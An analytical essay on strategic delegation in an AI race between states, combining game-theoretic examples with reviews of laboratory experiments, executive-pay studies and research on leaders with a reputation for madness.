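When state A appoints a bold delegate, state B can adjust its speed, appoint its own delegate, propose a deal, try to calm A's fears or sabotage A's programme. The best reply depends largely on how A's delegate would react to it and how long he is likely to stay in the post. The numbers below are again invented.

### Yield or match

In the race where speeds are strategic substitutes, A's delegate has a θ of 0.5 and chooses a speed of 7.2. If B yields, it slows to 2.4 and gets −20.2. B would do better to commit to a speed of about 4.6, because A's delegate slows by a third of a unit for each unit that B adds. B can make this speed believable by counter-delegation, which means answering A's appointment with a bold delegate of its own, ideally one with a θ of 2/3.

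| B's reply | Speeds of A and B | Payoffs of A and B | Harm to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 7.2, 2.4 | 14.4, −20.2 | 46.1 |
| Appoint a delegate with θ = 2/3 | 6.5, 4.6 | −4.7, −16.6 | 61.3 |
| Appoint a delegate with θ = 0.5 | 6, 6 | −18, −18 | 72 |
| Agree with A that neither has a delegate | 4, 4 | 8, 8 | 32 |

The best counter-delegate raises B's payoff by only 3.5 and lowers A's by 19.1, while the harm to each state rises by a third. B therefore gains far more if A believes its threat to appoint one than if it carries out the threat. If A is sure that B will appoint a counter-delegate, A expects −4.7 from appointing a bold delegate and 8 from keeping the decision. Choosing an even bolder delegate would not help, because no bold delegate brings A more than zero once B has made its best reply. A gets exactly zero from a delegate who ignores the danger entirely.

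B's threat to match A's appointment is credible because B gains by matching, unless the appointment would cause B trouble at home that outweighs a gain of 3.5. Even appointing an exact copy of A's delegate leaves B 2.2 better off than yielding. But the bolder A's delegate is, the less he reacts to B's speed and the less B gains. If A's delegate has a θ of 0.2, B's best counter-delegate leaves it only 1 better off than yielding, and if A's delegate ignores the danger, B gains nothing by appointing a counter-delegate. Yielding is also best for B if A has already fixed its speed by building data centres.

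B's threat to appoint a bold delegate if A does will deter A only if A also believes B's promise not to appoint one otherwise. If A keeps the decision, B could appoint a bold delegate anyway and get 14.4, leaving A with −20.2. If A expects this, it will want to appoint first.

Merzoni (2008), in *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, describes a market in which two owners can show restraint because each has time to respond to the other. The owners sign public contracts with their managers, which can be renegotiated once before the managers choose how much to produce. If one owner switches to a more aggressive contract, the rival's manager would earn less than he is willing to accept, so he demands new terms. Both firms then renegotiate and end up with the ordinary pair of aggressive managers. Because neither owner can gain by being aggressive, they can sustain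 the output that maximises their joint profit, although less cooperative outcomes are possible too. Two states would be in a similar position if each could see the other's appointment and respond before either had built anything.

Once both states have bold delegates, recalling both would raise A's payoff by 12.7 and B's by 24.6. But neither state can safely go first. If A alone recalls its delegate, A gets −9 and B gets 13.5. If B alone does so, B's payoff returns to −20.2. They would therefore have to act together, and each would have to see that the other had done so. If B has not yet appointed a bold delegate, A would lose 6.4 by recalling its own and B would gain 28.2. B could therefore pay A to do it, much as states in the bargaining models pay a hawkish leader.

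### Instructions that depend on the rival

Delegates can also help two states slow down together. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) show in *Observable Contracts* that when everyone knows the delegates' contracts, any Pareto optimal outcome (one where neither side can do better without the other doing worse) can become the only equilibrium. In the race example, both states going at 2.4 is such an outcome, and it gives each 14.4.

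Merzoni explains that a delegate's pay in their model depends on his own principal's payoff and stops rising once that payoff reaches its cooperative level. Suppose A and B each pay their delegate more as their own payoff rises to 14.4, and nothing extra beyond that. If both delegates were at 2.4 and B's delegate sped up to 4.8, B would get 20.2, but the delegate would earn nothing extra.

If A replaced its delegate with a bold one, B's payoff would fall below 14.4. B's delegate would then have the same incentives as B itself, and A could get at most 14.4 against him, which it already has. In this simple version, the delegates might also get stuck at a speed of 4, where neither can raise his pay by changing only his own speed. According to Fershtman and colleagues, suitable contracts can rule out such outcomes.

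*Observable Contracts as Commitments* (Katz, 2006) goes further by letting each contract depend on the other. A could instruct its delegate to go at 2.4 if B's delegate has the same instructions, and otherwise to act with a θ of 0.5. B would get 14.4 by adopting the same instructions and at most −16.6 by doing anything else.

Such instructions could be circular, because A's depend on B's, which depend on A's. Szentes (2015), in *Contractible Contracts in Common Agency Problems*, avoids this with contracts that refer to themselves, so that each side cooperates if the other has offered the identical contract. He gives the example of reciprocal trade agreements, in which a country commits to a low tariff on any partner that makes the same commitment. He also shows that competing firms could use these contracts to charge monopoly prices, and proposes banning them. Two AI companies that tied their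 release dates to each other in this way might reduce the danger, but they would also reduce competition.

Merzoni points out that a contract based on a target payoff pays the delegate the same for a wide range of actions, so it gives him no reason to work hard when the principal can't observe what he does. An AI company with a guaranteed reward for meeting its target might skip expensive safety checks that no official would see. Katz's result still holds when some of the delegates' actions are hidden.

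Polo and Tedeschi's *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games* models a game in which the contracts become public before the delegates act, and everyone can later verify what both delegates did. For AI, this would require each state to know the other's instructions and to measure how fast the other's companies were training new systems. The states would also have to rule out private side deals, because each would gain by secretly telling its delegate to speed up.

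Polo and Tedeschi find that public contracts can survive the chance of a secret deal if side payments waste some money, even a very small amount, and larger payments waste a larger share. The principals can then write contracts that make paying a delegate to break them cost more than it gains. A bribe to a government official might meet this condition because both parties have to conceal it, but a government can redirect an official without paying him anything. Polo and Tedeschi also find that sufficiently flexible contracts can support any outcome that both sides would accept, including inefficient ones, so the two states would still have to agree on a speed.

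### Reassurance

If A appointed a bold delegate because it fears what B would do with advanced AI, B might do best to calm that fear. This can work only if the delegate can be persuaded. In the trust example based on the RAND model, reassurance could sway a mildly bold delegate but not one with a θ below two thirds.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it had the ability. They worry that a frightened adversary might start a preventive war. A lagging state could use some of the same methods, although Patell and Guest leave that adaptation to future research.

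By restraint, Patell and Guest mean restraint in how a state uses AI, not in how fast it builds it. An official who worries about losing control of AI might insist on slow development and still be willing to dominate a rival with the finished system. The rival would learn little from his appointment about the danger it cares about most. Patell and Guest suggest choosing people whose careers show concern for other states' sovereignty.

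Their formal model explains why reassurance is difficult. Suppose each side's payoff is -10 from a preventive war and 0 from peace, and an aggressive state would gain 40 by using an overwhelming advantage. A restrained state cannot prove its restraint by spending money in advance, because an aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding the war and will spend at least as much to appear peaceful.

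A penalty for breaking a promise is more useful, because the state incurs it only if it attacks. With a penalty of 30, an aggressive state makes the promise, breaks it later and ends up 10 better off. With a penalty above 40, it keeps the promise, so the rival can relax without knowing which kind of state it faces. For the promise to reveal the state's intentions as well, an aggressive state must prefer an immediate war to making it. In this example, that requires a penalty of at least 50 and an expected loss of at least 10 if the aggressive state leaves its advantage unused, perhaps because its rival would catch up.

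Patell and Guest think that appointing a cautious person may be a weak signal on its own, because both foreign governments and those making the appointment may find it hard to see a person's commitment to restraint. An aggressive government could also appoint such a person and dismiss him later, unless it would lose more by doing so than it could gain by attacking.

Patell and Guest propose combining appointments with public statements and other measures, such as giving Congress more control over the use of force. More speculatively, they suggest keeping many of the country's AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction that could seize or destroy them if the country broke its word. They expect that less would be needed if the rival doubts that AI can provide an overwhelming advantage or that the United States would want to exploit it.

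### Pausing from behind

If B is far behind, a simpler option is to stop racing. B may prefer to lose to a safer AI system if it is going to lose anyway. If A can see that B has paused, it no longer has a reason to hurry and can use part of its lead to make its system safer.

The argument works only if B has little chance of winning, gains little from finishing second, and prefers a safe victory by A to a catastrophe. A must also be able to see B's pause, be confident of staying ahead if B starts again, and believe that going slower would make its own system safer.

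Suppose B values winning at 10, a safe victory by A at 2 and a catastrophe at −20. The risk of catastrophe is 30 per cent if both race and 20 per cent if A slows down after B pauses. If A does slow down, pausing gives B an expected value of −2.4, which is better than racing if B's chance of winning, assuming no catastrophe, is below 39 per cent. If A doesn't slow down, the risk stays at 30 per cent and pausing gives B −4.6, which is worse than racing if B has any chance of winning. If B thinks a victory by A would be as bad as a catastrophe, it should keep racing however small its chance of winning is.

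A bold delegate in charge of A weakens the argument, because he gives less weight to the reduction in risk. In the race with strategic substitutes, he would respond to B's pause by speeding up from 7.2 to 8, and B's payoff would fall from −20.2 to −32. The argument also assumes that AI progress is steady enough for A's lead to be reliable, and that the extra time is enough to solve serious safety problems.

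With strategic complements, a rival can gain by pausing even against a bold delegate. In that example, A's delegate with a θ of 0.5 chooses a speed of 9.33, while B goes at 6.67 and gets −55.1. If B stops, the delegate slows to 2.67, and B's payoff improves to −19.6. B would then be tempted to start again, so it needs a way to commit to stopping. It can do this by appointing a cautious delegate with a θ of at least 3.5, who stays at zero when A goes at 2.67.

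A gets 3.6 in this case, compared with −16 when neither state had a delegate. The earlier finding that a bold delegate is very bad for A in such a race therefore depended on B making the decision itself. If A can count on B to respond with an extremely cautious delegate, A benefits from appointing a bold one.

### Acting early

B may also consider attacking A's programme, even if A has a cautious leader. Suppose B has a good agreement with a dovish leader of A, but a hawk who would fight a war more effectively may soon replace him. The hawk would demand better terms, and the dove cannot bind his successor. If a war now would settle the matter too decisively for the hawk to reopen it, B may attack even though it knows the dove wants peace.

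B could instead treat the dove generously to help him stay in office. Attacking becomes more attractive the more likely the hawk is to take over, the more he would take back, and the longer the result of a war would last.

Patell and Guest calculate how much doubt about the future a rival can tolerate. If B would lose 10 from a preventive war and 100 from domination by A, it holds back only while it believes the chance that a restrained A will turn aggressive is 10 per cent or less. An official whose job depends on the next election may be unable to bring the risk that low, even if he is sincere.

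In an AI race, B would probably consider sabotage, such as a cyberattack on data centres, before war. The damage would have to last for the attack to be worthwhile. Suppose a hawk has a 40 per cent chance of taking over A and would then certainly dominate B, causing B a loss of 100. B's expected loss is 40. Suppose also that sabotage, including any retaliation, would cause B a loss of 10. Sabotage is worthwhile if it halves the expected loss from the hawk, which saves 20, but not if it reduces that loss by a fifth, which saves only 8. An attack that delayed A by only a few months might also help the hawk win office.

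A bold appointment gives the rival more reason to attempt sabotage. In the race with strategic substitutes, B would choose a speed of 6 and get a payoff of 36 if it could stop A's development completely. That is 28 more than B gets when neither state has a delegate, and 52.6 more than it gets after A has appointed its bold delegate and B has made its best counter-appointment. If sabotage had an even chance of success and a failed attempt left the race unchanged, B would give up as much as 14 to attempt it before the appointments and about 26 after them. A government that appoints a bold delegate therefore needs to protect its data centres better.

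B's reply depends as much on the expected change of leadership as on who is in office. If a milder official is likely to replace a bold one, B has a reason to wait. B has the strongest reason to act at once when a bold leader is expected to succeed a cautious one. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about whether any of this would lead to war over AI.

### When the rival is unsure

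B may not know whether A's delegate is really bold or only pretending. Suppose, in the race with strategic substitutes, that a pretender shares A's view of the danger. If B thinks there is a one in four chance that the delegate is really bold, it slows from 4 to about 3.6. At even odds it slows to 3.2, and at three in four to 2.8. So a doubtful reputation still makes B slow down, but not by much.

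Doubt about whether A's delegate is genuine makes counter-delegation more attractive to B in this race. If the delegate is genuine, appointing a counter-delegate with a θ of 2/3 raises B's payoff by 3.5. If he is known to be a bluff, the same appointment raises B's payoff from 8 to 13.5 and leaves A with −9. In the Chicken example, by contrast, B does best to hold unless it thinks the chance that A will race is below one third.

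B may also mistake a bold actor for A's delegate when A has not appointed one. Patell and Guest cite research by Xiao, who found that Chinese military researchers treated the capabilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power. A foreign government that thinks this way may respond to an AI company's ambitions as if the US government had chosen them.

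Confusing strategic substitutes with complements could do much more damage. Suppose B has to reply to A's bold delegate before it knows whether the speeds are substitutes or complements, but both delegates find out before they choose their speeds. Appointing a counter-delegate with a θ of 2/3 raises B's payoff by 3.5 if the speeds are substitutes. If they are complements, the two delegates drive each other up to speeds of 25.3 and 22.7, and B's payoff falls from −55.1 to −321.8. If B appointed a copy of A's delegate in that case, each delegate would respond to every extra unit of the other's speed with a full unit of his own, and the race would have no equilibrium.

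The extremely cautious delegate, with a θ of 3.5, lowers B's payoff by 11.8 if the speeds are substitutes and raises it by 35.6 if they are complements. Of the three replies, the bold counter-delegate is therefore best only if B puts the chance of complements below about 1.3 per cent, and the cautious one is best above 25 per cent. Between those thresholds, B should keep the decision for itself. The thresholds depend on the payoffs, but two bold delegates are especially dangerous when each speeds up in response to the other. Before matching A's appointment, B would want evidence of how A's delegate has reacted to B's progress, but a new delegate may have no such record.

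## Experiments: whether people appoint bold delegates and whether opponents yield

A bold appointment works only if the principal chooses a delegate who is bolder than the principal, but not too bold, and the opponent then gives way. Researchers can observe these two steps separately in laboratory experiments. Participants play for money under rules that make each delegate's incentives public and fix them for a while. These rules exclude secrecy and recall of the delegate, which weaken commitment in the models.

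### Opponents who do not yield

In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) used 72 students in Berlin to test the model in which firms compete on quantity. Each market had two firms, each with one student as owner and another as manager. In each of 15 "years", the two owners simultaneously chose between a contract that rewarded the manager for profit and one that added a bonus for sales. All four students saw both contracts, and each manager then chose one of four output levels.

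The next table shows what the owners would earn if the managers behaved as the theory predicts. The figures come from a payoff table in Huck, Müller and Normann (2000), *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets*, the working-paper version of the study.

| | Rival's owner rewards profit only | Rival's owner adds a sales bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner rewards profit only** | 400, 400 | 260, 450 |
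| **Owner adds a sales bonus** | 450, 260 | 290, 290 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both owners should have paid the bonus, but most did not. When the same two firms met throughout and the managers chose an output four times a year, owners paid the bonus in 18 per cent of cases. When each firm met a new rival every year, they paid it in 16 per cent of cases, and no owner paid it in the last five years. In a third version, with a new rival every year and only one output decision, they paid it in 27 per cent.

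People often cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but their cooperation usually fades with experience, and here it didn't. Huck and colleagues found a better explanation in how the managers behaved when only one had a bonus.

| | Output without the bonus | Output with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 16 | 28 |
| Same rival throughout | 23.0 | 24.3 |
| New rival each year, four decisions | 21.5 | 23.9 |
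| New rival each year, one decision | 20.6 | 26.3 |

In theory, each manager produces 20 when neither has a bonus, and a manager without a bonus cuts his output to 16 when his rival has one. In all three versions of the experiment, however, managers facing such a rival produced more than 20 on average. The managers with a bonus produced less than predicted. When the same firms met throughout, an owner who alone paid the bonus earned an average of 293 instead of the predicted 450. Given how the managers behaved, an owner did better without the bonus whatever the other owner chose.

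The managers lost little by refusing to yield. According to the payoff tables, if the aggressive manager produced 28 units, an opponent who produced 20 instead of 16 lost 2 of his 33 points and reduced the aggressive manager's 67 points by 12. His owner lost 20 points, and the aggressive manager's owner lost 100. Huck and colleagues suggest that the managers disliked earning less than their opponents and were willing to give up some of their own points to reduce the gap.

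A rival has the same opportunity in the first race example. With state A at a speed of 7.2, state B should slow to 2.4. If B stays at 4 instead, it loses only 2.6, while A loses 16.6. An angry or humiliated government might well accept the smaller loss.

Resistance was strongest when the same firms met repeatedly, which is the version closest to two leading AI states. Huck and colleagues suggest that the theory might predict behavior better when firms are unequal, because yielding might then produce a fairer result. Similarly, a leading state might yield to a weaker rival's bold delegate more readily than an equal would, since yielding would narrow the gap between them.

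### Choosing how bold the delegate should be

The owners in Berlin could only choose between an ordinary contract and a very aggressive one. Potters and Yang let 180 participants at Tilburg University choose anything in between, as well as contracts that made the delegate more cooperative. Each principal chose how much weight, from 0 to 2, her delegate's pay gave to her own earnings, and the other principal's earnings got 1 minus that weight. At a weight of 1, the delegate wants his principal to earn as much as possible. At 1.5, he gains when his principal earns more and loses when the other principal does. At 0.5, he cares equally about both principals' earnings.

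Each weight applied for three rounds. In every round, a principal and her delegate faced a randomly chosen pair, and all four players saw both weights before the delegates acted. The delegates' choices were strategic substitutes in half of the sessions, as when firms set quantities, and strategic complements in the other half, as when firms set prices. Potters and Yang made the two games as similar as they could. For each unit his opponent adds, a delegate with a weight of 1 does best to choose 0.4 less in the substitutes game and 0.4 more in the complements game.

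| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Weight predicted by theory | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Average weight chosen | 1.382 | 1.186 |
| Predicted payoff without delegation | 73.5 | 44.4 |
| Predicted payoff with delegation | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Principals' actual payoff | 64.5 | 44.6 |

With substitutes, the average weight and the principals' loss from delegating were both almost exactly what the theory predicts. Principals made their delegates aggressive in 74 per cent of cases and earned less than the theory predicts they would have earned without delegation. However, their choices varied widely. The most common choice was 2, the most aggressive contract available, and the five session averages ranged from 1.14 to 1.52, so few principals can have worked out the best contract.

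The opponents also yielded much less than the theory assumes. Potters and Yang estimate that raising a principal's weight by 1 made her own delegate choose about 1.4 more and the opposing delegate only about 0.1 less. The opposing delegate therefore chose roughly 0.08 less for each unit the aggressive delegate added, while the model's formulas imply about 0.29 less at the experiment's average weights.

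Potters and Yang noticed that delegates in the weaker position punished aggressive ones, as in Berlin, but not enough to make aggressive contracts clearly unprofitable. They calculated that the best weight, given how the delegates actually behaved, was 1.16. The principals chose 1.38 on average, which was close to the theoretical prediction but too aggressive.

Weak yielding would greatly reduce the value of a bold delegate in an AI race. In the first race example, B slows by half a unit for each unit A adds, so A's ideal delegate has a θ of 0.5 and raises A's payoff from 8 to 14.4. Suppose B slowed by only an eighth of a unit, about a quarter of the predicted amount, as in the Tilburg experiment. The same delegate would choose a speed of 6.8, B would slow only to 3.7, and A's payoff would fall to 3.9. A's ideal delegate would then have a θ of 0.875 and raise A's payoff by only 0.3. A government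 that overestimated how far its rival would yield could easily appoint someone too bold.

### Principals who avoid cautious delegates

With complements, principals should have chosen cooperative delegates, which would have led the opposing delegates to cooperate more too. Instead, principals chose aggressive contracts in about 60% of cases. The average weight was above 1 in every session and showed no sign of falling towards 0.6.

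Potters and Yang's explanation is that the delegates were already cooperative. Higher numbers in this game are more cooperative, like higher prices, and the delegates chose 7.3 on average when their contracts gave them reason to choose only 6.6. Experiments without delegates find the same tendency when choices are complements. A principal who expects her delegate to cooperate anyway has less reason to pay him for it, and may gain by making him slightly more competitive. Given how the delegates behaved, Potters and Yang calculate a best weight of 1.10, which is much closer than 0.6 to what principals chose.

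That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it independently, because Potters and Yang calculated the best weight from the same choices they wanted to explain. The principals may also have generally preferred aggressive delegates, since the average weight exceeded the calculated best weight in both games, by 0.09 with complements and 0.22 with substitutes.

Either way, the two principals earned 44.6 each, when cooperative contracts could have brought each of them 67.2 if the delegates had responded as predicted. In the second race example, where each state speeds up in response to the other, cautious delegates on both sides raise each state's payoff from −16 to −7.4. The Tilburg results suggest that governments might fail to appoint cautious delegates even when doing so would be in their interest.

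In both of these experiments, the principals tried to make their delegates aggressive through pay, but delegates do not always follow their incentives. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Duopolies with Endogenous Incentive Contracts* (2008), owners first chose whether to reward managers for profit and revenue or for profit and doing better than the rival firm. As predicted, most preferred the second kind of contract. But the managers' output did not respond to the type of contract or its terms as the theory predicts. Managers who were rewarded for beating the rival were more aggressive only when the other manager was rewarded for profit and revenue.

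The summary of that experiment suggests that fairness may matter more than the theory allows, and that managers may dislike very competitive pay. A later article by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues (2016), probably from the same project, supports the theory more. Potters and Yang report that owners in that study induced more aggressive behaviour by reducing their managers' pay when competitors earned more.

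A government usually looks for someone who is already bold, so it may have less trouble than an owner who has to make an ordinary manager aggressive. An accelerationist wants faster AI development without being offered a bonus, and a rival can read his years of past statements. None of these experiments let principals choose delegates for their convictions.

### Delegates in bargaining

A delegate may help a principal even without committing the principal to anything. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to divide a sum of money and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers got a larger share when a delegate acted for them, whether delegation was required or optional. Commitment cannot explain this, because an offer in the ultimatum game is final even without a delegate.

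One possible reason, which Huck and colleagues mention, is that a responder who rejects an unfair offer also hurts the delegate. In their working paper, they also suggest that a third player may make the game seem more competitive, so that people act more as the theory predicts. Either effect might carry over to AI. For example, a rival state might hesitate to punish a foreign AI company if the punishment also hurt the company's customers in other countries. But that hesitation would help a state with a cautious company as much as one with a bold company.

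Responders did worse with a delegate when proposers couldn't observe the delegation arrangement. According to Fershtman and Gneezy, proposers thought such a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. Koçkesen and Ok expected people to assume instead that a delegate with a hidden contract was tough. People may not make that inference unless they can see that the other side went to some trouble to hire the delegate. A government that appoints a bold official without making his instructions clear may therefore look weaker to its rival.

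People also use delegates to ease their consciences. Potters and Yang describe Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) as finding that principals may let a delegate make unfair decisions for them without feeling morally responsible. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, delegation instead protected the principal from punishment by others. A government might leave the pace of AI development to a company for either reason, and end up with a bold delegate without considering how its rival would respond. It would then have no particular reason to stop at the degree of boldness that served it best.

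### Leaders who seem mad

Political scientists have studied a more extreme version of Schelling's idea, the madman theory, in which a leader makes his threats believable by seeming irrational. Researchers can test the theory with survey experiments, showing different people different versions of a scenario and comparing their answers.

Schwartz (2023) ran five survey experiments in *Madman or Mad Genius* and found that seeming mad gives a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries. It also significantly harms the leader at home, which may cancel out some of the advantage abroad. Schwartz considers these results clearer support for the madman theory than most earlier research found.

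Responsible Statecraft's *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs* explains how the two effects are connected. Voters value competence and tend to disapprove of a leader who seems crazy, so foreign governments may doubt that he has enough support to carry out or sustain a threat. The article gives the example of President Trump pausing his tariffs for 90 days before reaching a single deal. A bold official who alarmed his own public would face a similar problem, because a rival that expected voters to force him out or restrain him would have less reason to slow down.

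Campbell-Seremetis (2020), in *Fanatics, Fools, and Madmen*, is more sceptical, arguing that leaders who seem irrational face more threats and force and do worse in negotiations. He tests the effects of perceived irrationality with survey experiments about a hypothetical dispute and about the nuclear crisis between the United States and North Korea. These experiments measure what members of the public would want their own country to do, so they are only indirect evidence of how a government would respond.

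CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox*, which summarizes a research talk based mainly on a survey and survey experiments, reports that a reputation for madness makes a leader's threats more credible but commitments to peace less credible, especially when the reputation is very strong. An adversary that expects a conflict whatever it does has no reason to comply with a threat.

How much this matters in an AI race depends on why the rival would give way. In Chicken, and in the race with strategic substitutes, B slows down even without a promise from A, because going faster would be too dangerous while A is racing. In the bargaining models, B makes a concession in exchange for restraint, so it has little reason to concede to a delegate who might race anyway.

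However, a bold delegate need not seem mad. Campbell-Seremetis notes that people call leaders irrational for different reasons, such as being biased, erratic or incompetent, and argues that researchers should separate these. Consistently saying that the danger of AI is small, when the government disagrees, does not by itself make an official any of these. His promises may be believable, and voters may regard him as competent. Experiments on leaders who seem mad may therefore overstate both the political damage at home from appointing him and the difficulty of making a deal with him.

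### From students to states

The students who took part in Tilburg earned less than €20 each on average, including €3 for turning up, and lost only a few cents when they refused to yield. States in an AI race might be much more willing to yield, because refusing may increase the risk to their own survival.

The experiments offer some support for this. In Huck and Müller's earlier test of commitment, followers rarely stood firm after a report that the leader had pushed. In Bagwell's example, which has the same structure as their game, a follower who stands firm loses half of its payoff. In the delegation experiment, managers who refused to yield gave up only about 6 per cent of theirs. The two experiments differ in other ways, including whether a delegate was involved, but people seem to yield more readily when they would lose more by resisting.

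Higher stakes also mean that a state needs a bolder delegate. Suppose that in the original Chicken example a joint race still carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, but each state would lose 300 in a disaster instead of 30. Racing against A would then leave B 29 worse off than holding, instead of 2, so wounded pride would be a much weaker reason to race. But A would now need a delegate with a θ below one thirtieth instead of one third, because anyone more cautious would hold if B raced. If B raced anyway, A would end up with −27 instead of zero.

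None of the market experiments included a disaster that could strike both sides. The closest was a low price, which slightly reduced both firms' profits. An experiment closer to an AI race would give both sides a chance of losing everything, make that chance rise with their combined speed, and let each principal choose how much her delegate stood to lose. It might show whether fear of a shared disaster makes opponents yield, or whether they still accept losses to punish an aggressive delegate.

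Two states would also have less opportunity to learn than the owners in Berlin, who made 15 choices each. In the first two versions, the owners paid the bonus less often as they discovered what it did. Inexperience doesn't seem to have made them reckless, since only 8 of the 36 paid the bonus in the first year, but those who did could try the other contract a year later.

Governments have advisers, intelligence services and years to prepare, so they may understand the contest better than students do. They also have to satisfy voters and allies who may object to yielding, whereas the students decided alone and anonymously. Because of these differences, we can't assume that any laboratory effect would be the same size for states. The failure to yield is still hard to reconcile with the theory, because the experiments ruled out hidden instructions to delegates and the recall of delegates, and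 these possibilities would give a real rival further reasons not to yield.

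## Statistical studies of executive pay and of leaders with a reputation for madness

In an experiment, the researcher decides who faces which delegate. Statistical studies lack that control but use evidence from real companies and governments, which had large sums of money or their own security at stake. The results are harder to interpret because companies and governments choose managers and leaders for reasons that may also explain what their rivals do next.

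### How pay varies between industries

Fershtman and Judd's model predicts that pay will depend less on profit, and more on revenue, where firms' actions are strategic substitutes. To test this, a researcher must first work out in which industries firms' actions are substitutes. Kedia (2006), in *Estimating product market competition*, developed a way to infer this from firms' quarterly accounts. The method estimates how much a firm's profit changes when it sells a little more, and whether that change rises or falls when its rivals sell more. If it falls, the firms' actions are substitutes.

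Bloomfield (2018) reports in *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay* that Kedia found that, in industries where firms' actions are complements, executives' pay depended more on their firm's performance, which fits the theory. But Bloomfield points out that the result comes from comparing industries, which may differ in other ways that affect pay. For example, if a firm's costs fluctuate unpredictably, its owners may reward revenue simply to protect the manager from a risk he cannot control.

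### A rule that made pay public

Bloomfield therefore looked at a 2006 change in the law. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, began requiring publicly traded companies to explain how they set executives' pay, including the targets and the reward for reaching them. Companies had rarely published such details before.

The rule lets researchers test Katz's argument that hidden contracts cannot influence a rival. If owners use revenue-based pay to make rivals back off, such pay should have become more common once rivals could read the contracts. The increase should also have occurred only in industries where actions are substitutes, and been strongest among firms large enough for their rivals to react to them.

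Bloomfield followed 866 firms from 2002 to 2009 and recorded whether any of each chief executive's pay depended on a sales target. In industries where actions are substitutes, about 15 per cent of firms had such pay before the rule, and roughly 10 per cent first adopted it in their first year under the rule. Among firms with above-median market shares, more than 15 per cent adopted it, compared with less than 7 per cent of the others. He found similar results when he used the number of competitors or industry concentration instead of market share.

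The timing also fits. Firms whose financial year ended in December had to comply for 2006, and most others a year later. The table shows the 2006 increase in the use of revenue-based pay among large firms that had to comply that year, minus the increase among large firms that did not, in percentage points. Bloomfield classified industries in three ways, because no single method is reliable.

| How he classified the industries | Actions are substitutes | Actions are complements |
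|---|---|---|
| Kedia's method | 13.2 | 2.3 |
| Share of buildings and equipment in firms' assets | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| Spending on research and advertising | 10.2 | −0.3 |

All three estimates for substitutes are statistically significant, and none of the estimates for complements is. The regulator wanted to inform investors, so it probably did not time the rule to suit competition in particular industries.

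A firm that had rewarded revenue for years but first disclosed it in 2006 could look like a new adopter. Bloomfield tried to prevent this by leaving out observations with vague disclosures, about 8 per cent of the total. He also checked targets for earnings and cash flow, which better reporting should have revealed too, and found no similar pattern. The share of pay at risk also did not change differently for the large firms. A reporting effect could therefore explain the results only if it were specific to revenue targets and to large firms in one kind of industry.

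Still, owners evidently have reasons besides the strategic one to reward revenue. The correlations in Bloomfield's summary statistics imply that chief executives had revenue-based pay in about 24 per cent of observations where actions were substitutes by Kedia's method, and about 40 per cent where they were complements. The theory predicts that such pay would be more common with substitutes. This does not undermine the results on timing, which compare each firm with itself before and after the rule.

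### Whether rivals backed off

Bloomfield also found that when a firm adopted revenue-based pay, its production costs rose by about 5 per cent relative to its assets, which suggests that it produced more. This happened whether or not the contract was public. Rivals' contracts affected a firm's production spending only when those contracts were public and actions were substitutes. In that case, firms spent 2.6 per cent less on production when their rivals' use of revenue-based pay was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation in the data.

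That response is suspiciously large. One standard deviation is only 6.4 percentage points of the rivals' market. If revenue-based pay raised a firm's output by 5 per cent, the rivals as a group would produce only about 0.3 per cent more. In the example of two identical firms choosing quantities, a firm's best response to that increase is to cut its own output by less than 0.2 per cent.

One possible explanation is that the measure understates how many rivals had such pay. Its average for all contracts, public or not, is about 3 per cent, although 31 per cent of the observations in the sample have revenue-based pay. Another possible explanation is that something else affected both the rivals' contracts and the firm's output. Bloomfield treats the results as suggestive, because firms chose when to adopt the contracts. The results show that firms produced less when rivals had aggressive public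 contracts, but they are a poor guide to how much a rival will cut its output.

Even if individual firms backed off, the owners as a group may not have gained. The published version of the study, *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021), reports that the new contracts coincided with higher spending on production and lower profit margins. This is what the prisoner's dilemma between owners predicts. Bloomfield's summary of the article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2021) describes executives' incentives as "strategic weapons". When several large firms adopt the same incentives, publishing the contracts may leave all of their owners worse off.

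The study suggests that a government that appoints a bold delegate will influence a rival more if the delegate's instructions are public. But the rule may also have made contracts harder to break. Bloomfield cites earlier research by Morse, Nanda and Seru, who found that companies routinely departed from pay plans they had announced voluntarily. After 2006, a company that did so had to explain why to investors. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of rivals seeing the contracts from the effect of their expecting companies to keep them. A government can change a published mandate in private, so publication alone might achieve little.

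Public contracts are not always binding on companies either. Kim and Shin, in *Enhanced Compensation Disclosure and Ex Post Discretionary Adjustments of Realized Performance*, find that companies often adjust the earnings figure used to calculate executives' bonuses after the results are in, and that this has become more common since 2006. Their finding concerns earnings per share, so it does not directly contradict Bloomfield's finding on revenue. Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen (2025), in *Crushing the Competition*, note that companies often disclose contract terms that reward managers for beating other firms, yet managers' pay shows little correlation with competitors' performance. A rival that reads only the published contract could therefore misjudge what the manager really wants.

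It is also unclear which of Bloomfield's industries an AI race resembles. His three methods give the same result for 21 of the 48 industries, but not for any of the three closest to AI. Two of the methods class business services, which include software, as an industry where actions are substitutes. Only one does so for computers, and only the third does so for electronic equipment, which includes chips. Since even years of company accounts do not settle how computer firms respond to each other, a government should be cautious about assuming that a rival state will slow down.

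### Leaders with a reputation for madness

States do not publish contracts for their leaders, but news reports describe what those leaders are like. In *Crazy like a Fox?*, McManus (2021) used such reports to measure each leader's reputation for madness, and distinguished strong reputations from slight ones. Her study was the first to test the madman theory on a large number of real cases. She later corrected an error in her data on states' relative military power, which changed some of her conclusions. The results below come from the corrected tables.

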